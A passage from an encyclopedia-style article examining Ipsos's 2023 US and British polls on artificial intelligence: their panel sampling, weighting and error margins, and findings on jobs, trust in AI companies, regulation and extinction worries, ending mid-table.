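# Ipsos polls on artificial intelligence in the United States and Britain, 2023

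## The surveys and how their samples were drawn

In 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Ipsos asked people in the United States and Britain about artificial intelligence (AI) in more than twenty national surveys. Ipsos is a market research and polling company that was founded in France in 1975 and had over 18,000 staff in 90 markets by 2023. In *AI has people worried, but hopeful*, a write-up of a survey from late March, Ipsos explained that many new AI tools were coming out and that it wanted to know how people felt about the tasks these tools could do. A month later, in *We are worried about irresponsible uses of AI*, it cited the speed of change and an open letter in which AI researchers urged developers to slow down. No outside client seems to have commissioned the American surveys, since Ipsos (2023) names no partner for them in its list of the year's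 American polls and puts its client polls under a separate heading.

For some surveys, Ipsos drew respondents from a random-sample panel, a standing group of people it had recruited from randomly chosen home addresses. For the others, it used an opt-in panel of people who had signed up for online surveys on their own.

| Survey | Country | Dates in 2023 | Sample | Panel type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
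| Consumer Tracker (at least 22 waves) | United States | 18–19 January to 5–6 December | about 1,100 adults per wave | Opt-in |
| KnowledgePanel poll | United States | 20–24 April | 1,008 adults | Random-sample |
| KnowledgePanel poll | United States | 16–18 June | 1,023 adults | Random-sample |
| *What the Future* poll | United States | 23–26 June | 1,120 adults | Opt-in |
| AI safeguards poll | United States | 24 July | 1,000 adults | Opt-in |
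| KnowledgePanel survey | Great Britain | 1–7 June | 5,450 people aged 16+ | Random-sample |
| KnowledgePanel survey | United Kingdom | 14–20 September | 5,098 people aged 16+ | Random-sample |

The Consumer Tracker is a roughly fortnightly survey on shopping, work, prices and the news. Ipsos was already running it in 2020 and still published it in August 2023 as a poll on consumer behavior during COVID-19. AI was one block of questions among many. The June topline (the document with a poll's full question wording and overall results) from Ipsos (2023) lists between 1,105 and 1,120 respondents for each wave from January to early June, and the mid-August topline from Ipsos (2023) lists 1,115. Ipsos did not ask most of the AI questions continuously, but it asked how familiar people were with AI in fourteen waves from early May to early December. The December topline from Ipsos (2023) lists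 all fourteen results together.

One of the two British surveys covers Great Britain, and the other covers the United Kingdom, which also includes Northern Ireland. Both include 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the American polls exclude.

Two other Ipsos surveys are separate from all of these, though people often confuse them. One is the May poll for Reuters, which surveyed 4,415 American adults, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023). The other is the 31-country survey of 22,816 adults in Ipsos' *Global Views on AI 2023* (2023). Ipsos reused some of that survey's questions in the December Consumer Tracker, according to its *Some of Americans' concerns about AI are waning*.

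### Random-sample panels

Ipsos has random-sample panels in the United States and Britain, both called KnowledgePanel but with separate members. People can join only by invitation, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel*.

To recruit panel members in the United States, Ipsos draws a new random sample of addresses every quarter from the Delivery Sequence File, the postal service's list of the addresses it delivers to. According to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel A Methodological Overview*, each household gets a letter, a reminder postcard and a further letter. About five weeks after the first mailing, Ipsos telephones households that have not replied, if it can match a landline number to the address. A household can join by post, by phone or online, and Ipsos tries to sign up everyone in it aged 13 or over. If a household has no internet access, Ipsos supplies a tablet or similar device and a free connection,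 because an online poll on AI would otherwise miss the people who have least to do with new software. Until 2009 Ipsos recruited by dialing random telephone numbers. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) explained that Ipsos switched because more and more households had only cellphones.

New members fill in a profile with details such as their age, education and household. Ipsos picks each poll's sample from the panel in two stages, described in *KnowledgePanel Sampling and Weighting Methodology*. It first gives every panel member a weight, so that the whole panel matches the adult population on gender, age, race, education, income, region, home ownership and several other traits, using population figures from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. It then selects members at random, with chances in proportion to their weights. If men under 30 make up 10% of adults but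 only 8% of the panel, each of them has a weight of 1.25 and is 1.25 times as likely as the average member to get the survey.

The chosen members receive an email with a link. Ipsos enters members in prize draws as an incentive and normally assigns them no more than one survey a week. It usually sends reminders after three days and starts phoning about four days after that. The June poll was over in three days, so it almost certainly did not follow that schedule.

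Some of those invited never answer, so Ipsos weights again afterwards, this time counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. It uses a technique called raking, in which a computer adjusts the weights to get the right mix of age and gender, then of race, then of education, and so on. Each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones, so the computer repeats the cycle until all the mixes are right at once. Ipsos then trims extreme weights to stop a few respondents from counting for too much. For the April poll, published as *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023), Ipsos weighted by age and gender, race and ethnicity, education, region, income and whether people lived in a metropolitan area. For the June poll, published in *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023), it added party identification, with targets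 from telephone polls by ABC News and The Washington Post.

The British panel dates from August 2020 and works in much the same way. Ipsos' *UK KnowledgePanel* (2022) describes the process:

1. Ipsos picks addresses at random from the Postcode Address File and sends each one three mailings.
2. Up to two people aged 16 or over in a household can sign up, online or on paper. About 4% of UK households have no internet access. People in them get a phone call, a tablet, an email address, basic internet access and technical help.
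3. For each survey Ipsos sorts the eligible members into groups by relevant traits and draws at random within each group.
4. Fieldwork lasts a week, with two reminders. On average 60–70% of those invited complete the survey.
5. Weights correct for unequal chances of selection and for groups that answer less often. Chances do differ: Ipsos recruited extra members in Scotland and Northern Ireland, for instance, and a household of five gets no more places than a household of two.

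This panel had over 25,000 members by the time of the September survey, which Ipsos reported in *Public attitudes to AI* (2023). In *Majority of Britons support government regulation of AI to prevent job losses*, Ipsos says little about how it weighted the June survey, except that it matched the data to known population proportions.

A completion rate of 60–70% covers only people who have already agreed to take surveys, and most households turn down or ignore the invitation to join. Ipsos (2021) found that about 5% of sampled addresses (2,019 of 40,000) joined in one round of American recruitment in 2019. Pew Research Center runs a similar panel, which Ipsos manages for it. In a survey on that panel in the summer of 2023, 87% of the members approached responded, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join or had since left (Pew Research Center, 2023). People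 cannot volunteer for Ipsos' American panel, but nearly all of those invited decline, so *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (Ipsos, 2026) goes too far in calling data from the panel, by then about 61,000 strong, "free from self-selection bias".

### Opt-in panels

For its opt-in polls, Ipsos takes respondents from its own online panel, from partner companies' panels and from "river" sampling, which sends people who are already online for some other reason straight to a survey. Ipsos states in its method notes that such a sample, which is not drawn from a list of addresses, "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense". It instead sets targets in advance for the sample's demographic make-up, then rakes the results to census figures on gender, age, race and ethnicity, region and education. It used this method for the Consumer Tracker and for the late June poll, whose topline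 is Ipsos' *What the Future* (2023). For the July poll, in *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), it also weighted by party and by recent use of AI chat programs.

Opt-in samples can be collected quickly. Ipsos interviewed all 1,000 people for the July poll in one day. But in its overview of KnowledgePanel, Ipsos acknowledges that opt-in samples omit households without internet access and contain too many very heavy internet users. That might be tolerable for most topics, but it is more of a problem for AI, since people who spend more time online are probably more likely to have tried a chatbot and to have a view of it.

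Weighting by age and education only partly corrects the bias in a sample recruited online. If the sample has too few retired women without a degree, Ipsos gives more weight to the answers of those it has. But those women signed up to answer online surveys, and their answers are used to represent women of the same age who do not own a computer.

### Margins of error and credibility intervals

For a random-sample poll Ipsos publishes a margin of sampling error, the range that allows for chance in who was selected. The calculation for the April poll is short:

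1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.15 / 1,008) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points

The 1,008 is the number of respondents. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion splits evenly, the least certain case. The 1.96 sets the confidence level. If Ipsos repeated the poll many times and chance in selection were the only source of error, about 95% of the results would fall within the margin of error of the true figure.

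The 1.15 is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance. Unequal weights reduce precision because a respondent who counts double adds less information than two respondents would. A common formula, from Leslie Kish, multiplies the number of respondents by the sum of the squared weights and divides by the square of the summed weights. The result is 1 when all weights are equal. With a design effect of 1.15, the 1,008 people in April gave about as much precision as 877 equally weighted respondents. The June poll had a design effect of 1.23, and the same calculation gives the 3.4 points that Ipsos published for it.

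A difference between the April and June polls has to exceed about 4.7 points to count as a real change, because both polls carry error (the two margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares). Results for small groups are much less certain, with a margin of 6.1 points for the 286 Republicans in the April poll. Ipsos gives no margins in its notes on the British surveys, but they would be about 1.5 points each if the design effect were like that of the American polls.

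None of this applies to an opt-in poll, because the formula measures how far chance alone can move a result when every adult had a known probability of selection. In an opt-in panel nobody knows those probabilities, and for someone who never goes online the probability is zero. The resulting error does not shrink as the sample grows, so ten thousand volunteers can be wrong in the same direction as one thousand. The formula is also only an approximation for KnowledgePanel, because Ipsos knows the probability that it will invite a household but not the probability that the household will accept.

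Ipsos writes that margins of error "are not applicable" to its opt-in polls and gives a credibility interval instead. This range comes from a statistical model and depends on the modelers' assumptions. For example, Ipsos interviewed 1,115 adults for both the August 2020 and November 2022 waves of its Consumer Tracker, but it gives an interval of 3.3 points for the first and 3.6 for the second.

For each opt-in poll in 2023, Ipsos published a basic range and one adjusted for a design effect of 1.5. These are 3.6 and 5.1 points for the early June Consumer Tracker and the late June poll, and 3.8 and 5.3 points for the July poll. A design effect of 1.5 should multiply the range by the square root of 1.5, which would turn 3.6 into 4.4. Instead, each adjusted figure is exactly 1.5 points higher than the basic one, as if Ipsos had added the design effect. The wider range is at least cautious, but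 neither range measures how unusual the volunteers are.

### Pew's test against official figures

Researchers can find out how unusual the people in an opt-in sample are by asking them questions with known answers. Pew did this in a study published in 2023, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* ("probability-based" means random-sample). In June and July 2021 it gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults in six samples of about 5,000, three from random-sample panels and three from opt-in sources. It weighted all six in the same way, then compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records, on matters such as voting, health, work and family. If 47% of voters chose a candidate and the figure from a sample was 42%, the error was 5 points.

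| Average error, in percentage points | Random-sample panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 28 benchmarks | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Adults aged 18–29, 25 benchmarks | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Hispanic adults, 25 benchmarks | 3.6 | 10.8 |

Even the least accurate random-sample panel was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 5.0 for the most accurate opt-in sample. The random-sample panels did worse on one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 presidential election. All three overstated it by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure. People who accept an invitation to take surveys for years are apparently more likely to vote, and Pew's weighting did not fully correct for that.

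Much of the error in the opt-in samples seems to have come from people who did not answer sincerely. Pew asked everyone 16 yes-or-no questions. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least ten, as did 15% of those under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults. On the random-sample panels, the shares were 1% to 2%. Pew calls these people bogus respondents, and they distort results most when the true figure is low. If 5% of the public has done something and 8% of a sample says yes to everything, the poll will show about 13%. Questions about using a new technology are vulnerable to this error, and questions that ask people to agree with a statement probably are too. Better weighting does not fix the problem. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024), which builds on Pew's study, points out that the usual methods for making opt-in samples more representative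 assume that the answers are accurate.

Pew did not name its suppliers, apart from its own panel, so its figures do not show how accurate Ipsos in particular is. For the American KnowledgePanel, Ipsos (2026) cites a 2023 study that found an average difference of 3.3 points from outside benchmarks. That is a little worse than Pew's average for random-sample panels, though the two may not have used the same benchmarks. There is no comparable figure for opinions about AI on either kind of panel, because no government keeps an official count of those opinions.

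## What the random-sample polls found in the United States and Britain

### The April poll in the United States

Ipsos' *Tech and Society Survey* (2023) found that 39% of Americans had a favorable opinion of AI in April 2023 and 43% had an unfavorable one, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of these opinions were mild, with 24% only leaning favorable and 15% only leaning unfavorable. More people were "very unfavorable" (13%) than "very favorable" (2%). Another 17% did not know or were not familiar with AI.

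Ipsos also listed twelve topics and asked how concerned people were about each. The impact of AI on jobs and society ranked tenth, with 71% concerned, including 28% who were very concerned. By comparison, 87% were concerned about crime, 86% about hacking and 76% about deepfakes. The only topic below 50% was layoffs in the tech sector. Most people will apparently say they are concerned about almost anything a pollster lists, so AI's rank is more informative than the 71%. Asked about the next few years, 55% expected AI to be "another piece of technology among many" and 36% expected it to change American society fundamentally.

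Ipsos asked who should prevent harm from AI in a forced-choice question, which offered two statements and no middle or "don't know" option. Of the respondents, 53% chose the statement that the company developing the AI has the responsibility to "ensure it is accurate and not harmful", and 44% chose the statement that the government has the responsibility "to set rules and limit risks of AI". Another 4% skipped the question.

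The two statements are compatible. A carmaker is responsible for making brakes that work, and the government still sets safety standards for brakes. Respondents who agreed with both statements had to pick one, so the 53% includes an unknown number of people who also wanted government rules. Jackson, Feldman and Mendez (2023), in *How do Americans feel about generative AI?*, Ipsos' July report on the poll, concluded that "Americans want businesses to regulate AI". But the first statement is about making a safe product and doesn't mention regulation. In another forced choice in the same poll, 75% thought "unchecked development" of AI was the bigger risk, while 21% chose government regulation that slowed it down. That question was also slanted, since it linked unchecked development to "disinformation and economic chaos" and regulation only to other countries taking the lead.

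People who gave companies the responsibility did not necessarily trust them with it. Ipsos asked how much people trusted the companies developing AI to do so "carefully and with the public's well-being in mind". Only 2% said a great deal and 21% said somewhat, while 36% said a little and 39% said not at all. Since 53% gave companies the responsibility and 75% had little or no trust in them, at least 28% of adults must have done both. Ipsos's May press release put the share who did trust the companies at 25%, but the topline has 23%. Jackson and colleagues wrote that 75% "distrust" the companies, which is too strong a word for the 36% who trusted them a little.

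Respondents also said whether they supported or opposed a list of policies. The most popular was a requirement that companies disclose when they have used AI to create content, which 80% supported and 7% opposed. A temporary government ban on using AI systems in the United States "until they are better understood" had 44% in favor and 41% against. The ban was a drastic proposal because it would have stopped people from using AI, whereas that spring's open letter was about slowing its development.

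Jackson and colleagues summed up the policy results as support for some regulation "but no bans". The temporary ban did not have majority support overall, but at least as many people supported it as opposed it, and Republicans supported it by 53% to 33%. On the same list, 64% supported government bans on certain apps or technology for national security reasons. The report's chart, under a heading about Americans not wanting to ban or limit technology, leaves that result out.

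### Was AI a partisan issue?

Jackson and colleagues wrote in their key findings that political polarization was "not an issue for AI yet", but warned that it could become one. They argued that partisanship was less pronounced around AI than around other technology products, such as social media. Their evidence was a chart of net favorability, which is the favorable share minus the unfavorable share. The topline has a second relevant question, about whether various things have a good or bad impact on the lives of average Americans. The table gives net scores for both questions.

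| Net score, April 2023 | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Favorable minus unfavorable** | | | |
| AI | −19 | +5 | 24 |
| Big tech | −1 | +23 | 24 |
| Technology companies | +20 | +48 | 28 |
| Social media companies | −51 | −19 | 32 |
| **Good impact minus bad impact** | | | |
| AI | −25 | +13 | 38 |
| Mobile communications technology | +60 | +75 | 15 |
| Technology industry | +44 | +63 | 19 |
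| Internet technology | +48 | +71 | 23 |
| Social media | −51 | −6 | 45 |

The gap between the parties in favorability was as wide for AI as for big tech, and slightly narrower than for technology companies and social media companies. Each gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, which is too large to rank the four with confidence. On the second question, AI divided the parties much more than the technology industry or the internet did, and nearly as much as social media. Ipsos' claim is therefore hard to defend as a description of how people felt about AI.

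Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on some of the other questions. Nearly equal shares were concerned about AI's impact on jobs and society (72% and 73%), and large majorities of both wanted disclosure of AI content (82% and 85%). Few in either party had much trust in AI companies (20% and 26%). They disagreed about who should limit the harm. Among Republicans, 65% chose companies and 33% chose the government, while 43% of Democrats chose companies and 55% chose the government. That is the parties' usual disagreement about regulation, and it probably had little to do with AI in particular. Support for the temporary ban is harder to explain that way, because it was higher among Republicans (53%) than Democrats (43%).

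### How many people had used generative AI?

Jackson and colleagues reported that 16% of Americans had used some type of generative AI and that 20% had used an AI chat or text program in the past month. They listed the figures one after the other without comment. The second figure could not be higher if both questions covered the same kind of software, since everyone who used it in the past month has used it at some point. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because the same 1,008 people answered both questions.

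The difference between 20% and 16% probably comes from the wording of the questions. According to the topline from Ipsos, the question that got 20% asked about "an artificial intelligence (AI) chat or text program (chatbot)". Many people would call the automated assistant on a bank's or an airline's website a chatbot. Ipsos had a separate item for customer service chat programs, to which 41% said yes, but people could count the same assistant under both. The question that got 16% asked whether people had ever used "a generative AI system", a new and technical term, and named ChatGPT, Bard, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. Ipsos introduced the names with "i.e.", meaning "that is", so they read as a complete list. Someone who had used only a different program, or who did not recognize the name of the one they had used, would have said no.

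The difference was five points among Republicans, Democrats and independents, which also suggests that the questions caused it. For tools like ChatGPT, 16% is the better estimate, because respondents were given examples. Only 143 respondents were in this group, so the results on what they used the tools for have a margin of error of about nine points. The most common use was making pictures (41%), followed by writing text for a job (29%).

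### The June poll in the United States

In June, Ipsos found that 83% of Americans did not trust the companies developing AI to do so responsibly, while 15% did. The parties again hardly differed, as 86% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats lacked this trust.

The eight-point increase from 75% in April is larger than the 4.7 points needed to rule out chance, but it does not show that trust fell. In April people could choose among four levels of trust, and Ipsos counted "somewhat" as trust and "a little" as a lack of it. The June results have only two categories, trust and no trust, so someone with mixed feelings could easily have been counted as trusting in one poll and not in the other. The April question also described good conduct in more detail. Both polls still support the conclusion that most Americans had little confidence in AI companies.

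Most people (72%) did not trust the federal government to regulate AI either. The share varied widely by party, from 88% of Republicans to 72% of independents and 53% of Democrats. This helps explain the answers to the forced-choice question in April. Many Republicans who made companies responsible for preventing harm probably did so because they trusted the government even less, not because they had faith in the companies.

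In the same poll, 63% thought companies profiting from AI should be responsible for funding job creation and training for people who could lose their jobs to it. Majorities in both parties agreed (74% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans), as did 68% of people with a high school diploma or less and 58% of those with a college degree.

Ipsos also asked who was most responsible for solving particular problems, this time offering four answers: companies, the government, individual consumers or unsure. For creating or keeping local jobs, 42% chose companies and 14% the government. For protecting artists and other creators from unfair use of their work, 31% chose the government and 24% companies. On misinformation and on discrimination by AI, companies and the government were within two points of each other. No answer reached 50% on any of these problems, and around a third of people were unsure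 about some of them. The 53% majority for companies in April therefore depended on the question offering only two answers.

In the June poll, 21% said they had used an AI chat program in the last six months. The April figure was almost the same, at 20%, but covered only a single month. Six months should have taken in many more people, which is another reason to doubt the April figure.

### Britain in June: jobs

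The first British survey was mostly about work. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that the government should bring in new rules or laws to prevent possible job losses from AI, and 64% agreed while 14% disagreed. The statement describes a harm and offers a remedy without mentioning any drawback, and questions like that tend to get high agreement. Ipsos did not ask, for instance, whether people would still want such laws if they made British companies less competitive.

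Only 12% agreed that AI would create "far more new job opportunities than the jobs that are lost", while 55% disagreed. People who expect AI to create slightly more jobs than it destroys, or to cause no net change, should also disagree with this statement, so the 55% is not the share of Britons who expected AI to reduce employment. One chart title in Ipsos' *Attitudes toward AI at work* (2023) omits "far" and gives the 12% as the share who expect AI to create more jobs than are lost, which makes the public sound more pessimistic than the answers justify.

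A third statement was that businesses should embrace AI in the workplace if it saves time and resources. Overall, 46% of adults agreed, including 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates. The Ipsos press release gives the non-graduate figure as 40% in its summary but 46% in its main text. The Ipsos charts show that 40% is correct and that 46% is the figure for all adults. A calculation from the sample sizes confirms this. With 1,722 graduates and 3,677 non-graduates, 40% agreement among non-graduates gives the published total of about 46%, while 46% agreement would give a total of over 50%.

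The questions about people's own jobs went only to the 2,879 respondents who were in work.

| Expected effect of AI on own job | In 12 months | In 2–3 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely unaffected | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| Help with some aspects, main activities unaffected | 39% | 42% | 38% |
| Substantial change to main activities | 9% | 16% | 21% |
| Job will cease to exist | 2% | 2% | 5% |

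The last three rows for five years add up to 64%, which Ipsos reported at the top of its release as the share of "Britons" who thought AI would affect their job. The figure is a share of workers, not all Britons, and more than half of them expected only some help with part of the job. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to expect an effect within five years (80% against 56%), but few in either group expected to lose their job to AI (5% and 6%).

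Workers were more worried about other people's jobs than about their own. Given a list of sectors and asked where AI would reduce opportunities within two to three years, 61% of all respondents picked customer service and 55% picked manufacturing. Only 10% picked healthcare and 4% the care sector.

### Britain in September: risk and regulation

In September Ipsos asked whether AI was more of a risk or an opportunity for several things. For British society, 39% saw more of a risk, 19% saw more of an opportunity, and 35% saw as much of one as the other. Respondents were most negative about national security, where 52% saw more of a risk and 13% more of an opportunity. Risk also led opportunity by 32% to 23% for the economy and by 29% to 22% for "you personally".

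In the same survey, 44% were comfortable with AI that detects potential security threats and 31% were uncomfortable, so the national security figure does not mean that people objected to the authorities using AI for security. People may have been thinking of what hostile countries or criminals could do with the technology, though Ipsos did not ask. Comfort ranged from 66% for improving the flow of traffic to 10% for targeting people with political content and advertising.

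Asked whether AI would lead to the extinction of the human race, 19% of respondents thought it likely, 54% thought it unlikely, 18% said neither and 9% did not know. Ipsos reported this without a time frame, so a person who thinks AI will end humanity in 500 years could give the same answer as one who expects it by 2040. The answers also don't specify probabilities, and someone who puts the risk at 10% would probably answer "unlikely" but might still be very worried. Men and people over 65 answered "unlikely" more often than others. People who said they knew at least a fair amount about AI were more likely to have an opinion in either direction.

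Most respondents (59%) thought regulation was developing more slowly than AI technology, while 11% thought it was keeping pace and 3% thought it was ahead. About a quarter did not know. Majorities also thought the British government (60%), governments working together (64%) and technology companies (57%) were doing too little to regulate AI. Few respondents can have been following the details of regulation, since only 25% claimed to know at least a fair amount about AI itself. The answers are better evidence that people wanted more regulation in general than that they supported any particular law.

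### Later surveys on the British panel

Ipsos repeated the question about risk and opportunity on the same panel in March 2024 (5,150 people) and from 30 May to 4 June 2025 (3,727 people). The 2025 wave seems to be the latest with published results. The figures below come from the September 2023 survey, Ipsos' *Public Trust in AI* (2024) and the full tables in Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025).

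| More of a risk / more of an opportunity | September 2023 | March 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 52% / 13% | 53% / 11% | 59% / 11% |
| Society | 39% / 19% | 39% / 19% | 45% / 16% |
| The economy | 32% / 23% | 33% / 23% | 39% / 20% |
| Public services | – | 32% / 26% | 38% / 23% |
| You personally | 29% / 22% | 29% / 22% | 31% / 23% |

Almost nothing changed in the first six months. Over the next fourteen months, the share who saw more of a risk rose by six points on every subject except people's own lives. These increases are too large to be chance, even though the 2025 sample was less precise than its size suggests. It had only 127 people aged 16 to 24, whom Ipsos weighted to count as 447. Applying Kish's formula to the age groups alone gives a design effect of 1.43, well above those of the American polls. Even so, a change of more than about three points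 between 2024 and 2025 is probably real. *What the UK thinks about AI* (2025), Ipsos' summary of the results, describes public caution as a "consistent finding" and does not mention the increase.

Young people were much more positive than older people about what AI meant for them, but not about what it meant for the country. Among those aged 25 to 34, 34% saw AI as more of an opportunity for them personally and 20% as more of a risk. Among those aged 75 and over, the figures were 7% and 45%. But 65% of 16-to-24-year-olds saw AI as a risk to national security, about the same as the 64% of people aged 75 and over.

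Opinion of AI worsened while more people were learning about it. The share who said they knew at least a fair amount about AI was 25% in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. In March 2024, 63% did not use generative AI in their personal lives, and in 2025, 47% had not used it in the previous 12 months. The question's wording changed between the two surveys, but probably not enough to explain the whole drop.

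In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) used the 2025 survey to argue that people will warm to AI as they use it. Ipsos ran that survey with the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. Among people who had never used generative AI, 56% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. Weekly users were also more positive after the analysis allowed for age, gender, education, income and occupation. Gilbert and Zandermann acknowledged that the cause could run the other way, since people who like AI are more likely to use it. If use does improve opinions, the effect was too weak to stop the national figures from getting worse as use spread.

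There is less later data on the other questions from 2023. Ipsos' 2024 report repeats the September 2023 result that 59% thought regulation was lagging behind. On jobs, under 2% of workers in 2025 expected to lose theirs to AI within 12 months, according to Gilbert and Zandermann, much the same as the 2% in June 2023. In 2025 Ipsos also asked a new question about jobs policy, which included the trade-off that the 2023 question lacked. *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services* reports that 60% wanted the government to be cautious and put protecting jobs ahead of rapid development, while 23% wanted rapid adoption to make Britain a leader in jobs created by AI.

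## What the opt-in polls found in the United States

### Jobs

In the Consumer Tracker of 31 January to 1 February, Ipsos found that 64% of American adults wanted the government to "take action" to prevent potential job losses from AI, while 19% disagreed. In late April, Ipsos found that 63% agreed and 26% disagreed. Opposition grew mainly because fewer people answered "don't know" (11%, down from 17%). In the first poll, strong Republicans and strong Democrats agreed in nearly equal numbers, according to Ipsos' *Younger employed Americans are more concerned about AI replacing their jobs*.

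In the British survey in June, 64% of Britons also agreed, but with a different statement. It mentioned new "regulations or laws", which is more specific than the "action" in the American statement, which could also cover retraining or unemployment pay. Britons could answer "neither agree nor disagree", and 18% did, while Americans had to take a side or say they didn't know. The American sample also came from an opt-in panel, where some people agree with whatever they are shown. These differences suggest that support for protecting jobs was stronger in Britain than in the United States.

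Wording also explains much of why Americans appeared more optimistic than Britons about jobs. In April, 39% of Americans agreed that AI would create enough new jobs "to make up for the jobs that are lost", compared with the 12% of Britons who expected "far more" new jobs than lost ones. Someone who expected AI to create as many jobs as it eliminated could agree with the American statement but not the British one.

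Ipsos asked American workers about the threat to their own jobs in three different ways.

| Date in 2023 | What workers had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January–1 February | How likely AI is to replace their job within five years | 30% likely, 61% not likely |
| 25–26 April | Whether they agree that AI will replace their job within five years | 21% agree, 68% disagree |
| 23–26 June | Whether AI will threaten their job or help make it easier | 43% threaten, 57% make easier |

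The drop from 30% to 21% does not show that workers became less worried, because the wording of the question changed. Someone who saw a one-in-four chance of losing their job to AI might have called that "somewhat likely" in February, but would probably have disagreed in April with the statement that AI *will* replace their job. Wording may not be the whole explanation. Ipsos made the same switch in a question about whether AI would change how people do their jobs, and the result barely moved (46% called it likely in February and 47% agreed in April). More respondents in April also said they were at least somewhat familiar with the concept of AI (82%, compared with 74% in early February).

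The June result is higher because workers had only two answers to choose from, and because AI can threaten a job without replacing it. Ipsos (2023) told respondents to pick the closer statement even if neither was exactly right, so a worker who expected no effect still had to pick one.

In February, 36% of workers without a college degree expected AI to replace them, compared with 22% of graduates. Among younger workers, 46% expected it. Americans seem to have worried more about jobs in general than about their own. In late March, Ipsos found that 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on blue-collar jobs and 43% on white-collar jobs.

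Ipsos wrote some of these questions with help from ChatGPT. For the January wave, it asked the chatbot to draft a survey about AI, which its staff then edited, according to Ipsos' *We used ChatGPT to help us poll Americans about AI*. ChatGPT suggested opening with a question about familiarity and proposed asking whether AI's work could be inaccurate or biased (56% said it could). ChatGPT also helped with the February questions on jobs and the April list of possible regulations. Because of the editing, it is hard to tell whether using ChatGPT affected the results.

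Ipsos also used ChatGPT to analyze the February data, which was riskier. Ipsos staff pasted in the results, edited the five bullet points that the chatbot wrote, and published them. One bullet point gives the share of workers who thought replacement "somewhat likely" as 22%, but the topline figure is 19%.

### Extinction and other risks

On 30 May 2023, several hundred AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 6–7 June, Ipsos asked 1,108 American adults how worried they were about twelve possible problems with AI. Of the respondents, 46% were worried about human extinction and 45% were not.

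Of the twelve items, extinction worried the fewest respondents. Impersonation to get unauthorized information worried the most (80%), followed by content "being manipulated without me knowing what's real and what isn't" (79%). The two items just above extinction, online bullying and not understanding how the algorithms work, each worried 58%. But 22% were *very* worried about extinction, about the same as for bullying (23%) and slightly more than for not understanding the algorithms (20%).

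In the same survey, 57% agreed that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a top global priority", and 30% disagreed. At least 11% of respondents must therefore have agreed without saying they were worried. That is reasonable, since a person can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to guard against it. But some of the agreement probably came from the wording. Few people will readily say that preventing human extinction should not be a priority, and Ipsos did not ask respondents to rank it against war, disease or climate change.

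The 46% is also consistent with Ipsos's September poll, in which 19% of Britons said AI was likely to cause human extinction, because people can worry about something they think unlikely.

Six of the twelve worries had also been on the list in April. The total share who were worried rose by no more than five points on any of them. The share who were very worried rose more, from 31% to 41% for being unable to tell AI content from human work, from 34% to 41% for misinformation, and from 31% to 38% for owners of AI tools sharing private data. Both surveys were Consumer Tracker waves, so this comparison is better than most of those Ipsos made that year. A fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which circulated in May, may have contributed to the rise, although only 24% of respondents said they were familiar with that story. The longer June list may also have had an effect, because it contained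 several new items about deception.

### Regulation

Most Americans supported almost every proposal Ipsos asked about. In the late April wave, 81% backed guidelines requiring that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and 77% wanted companies to disclose information such as their data sources and training processes. Licenses or certifications for AI developers had 74% support, and a dedicated oversight body had 69%. The only proposal without a majority was tax breaks for companies that use AI responsibly, which 40% supported and 41% opposed.

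Yet just before that list, only 38% of the same respondents said the government should have a major role in overseeing AI, while 49% wanted a minor role and 13% wanted none. At least 36% of adults therefore supported licensing but did not want the government to have a major role, although requiring developers to have a license is a major role by most standards. People probably saw licensing as a sensible precaution but answered the question about "a major role" based on their opinion of government in general. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want a major government role (45% against 31%), according to Ipsos.

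Support for government oversight fell further when the alternative was oversight by companies. In late June, Ipsos asked people which of two futures they most wanted, and 57% chose one where the companies building AI monitor it, while 43% chose one where government does. The result was similar in April, when 53% of the random-sample panel gave companies the responsibility for preventing harm in a forced choice. Because the two polls used different kinds of sample, the preference for companies on such questions is probably not caused by the opt-in panel.

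As in April, many in the majority that favored companies probably also wanted government rules. In the July poll, 71% said Congress should turn AI companies' voluntary commitments into legal requirements, according to Ipsos.

Two other pairs in the late June poll show how much answers to a forced choice depend on the alternative. 56% wanted to ban AI tools in classrooms when the alternative was letting students use them for their work, but 68% wanted schools to teach students to use AI responsibly when the alternative was not discussing it in classrooms at all. At least 24% of respondents must have chosen both the ban and the teaching.

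A support-or-oppose question has the opposite weakness, because respondents give up nothing by saying yes. Mentioning a cost can lower support even for nearly the same policy. In April, 62% supported "funding research into AI and its uses" and 23% opposed it. In November, Ipsos asked about "increasing federal funding for research on AI", which 48% supported and 36% opposed. Opinion could have changed in six months, but the explicit reference to more federal spending is a more likely cause of most of the drop.

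The November question was part of a list that Ipsos drew from an executive order on AI, a set of instructions to federal agencies that President Joe Biden had signed on 30 October. Ipsos asked 1,120 adults about ten items on 7–8 November:

| Policy | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
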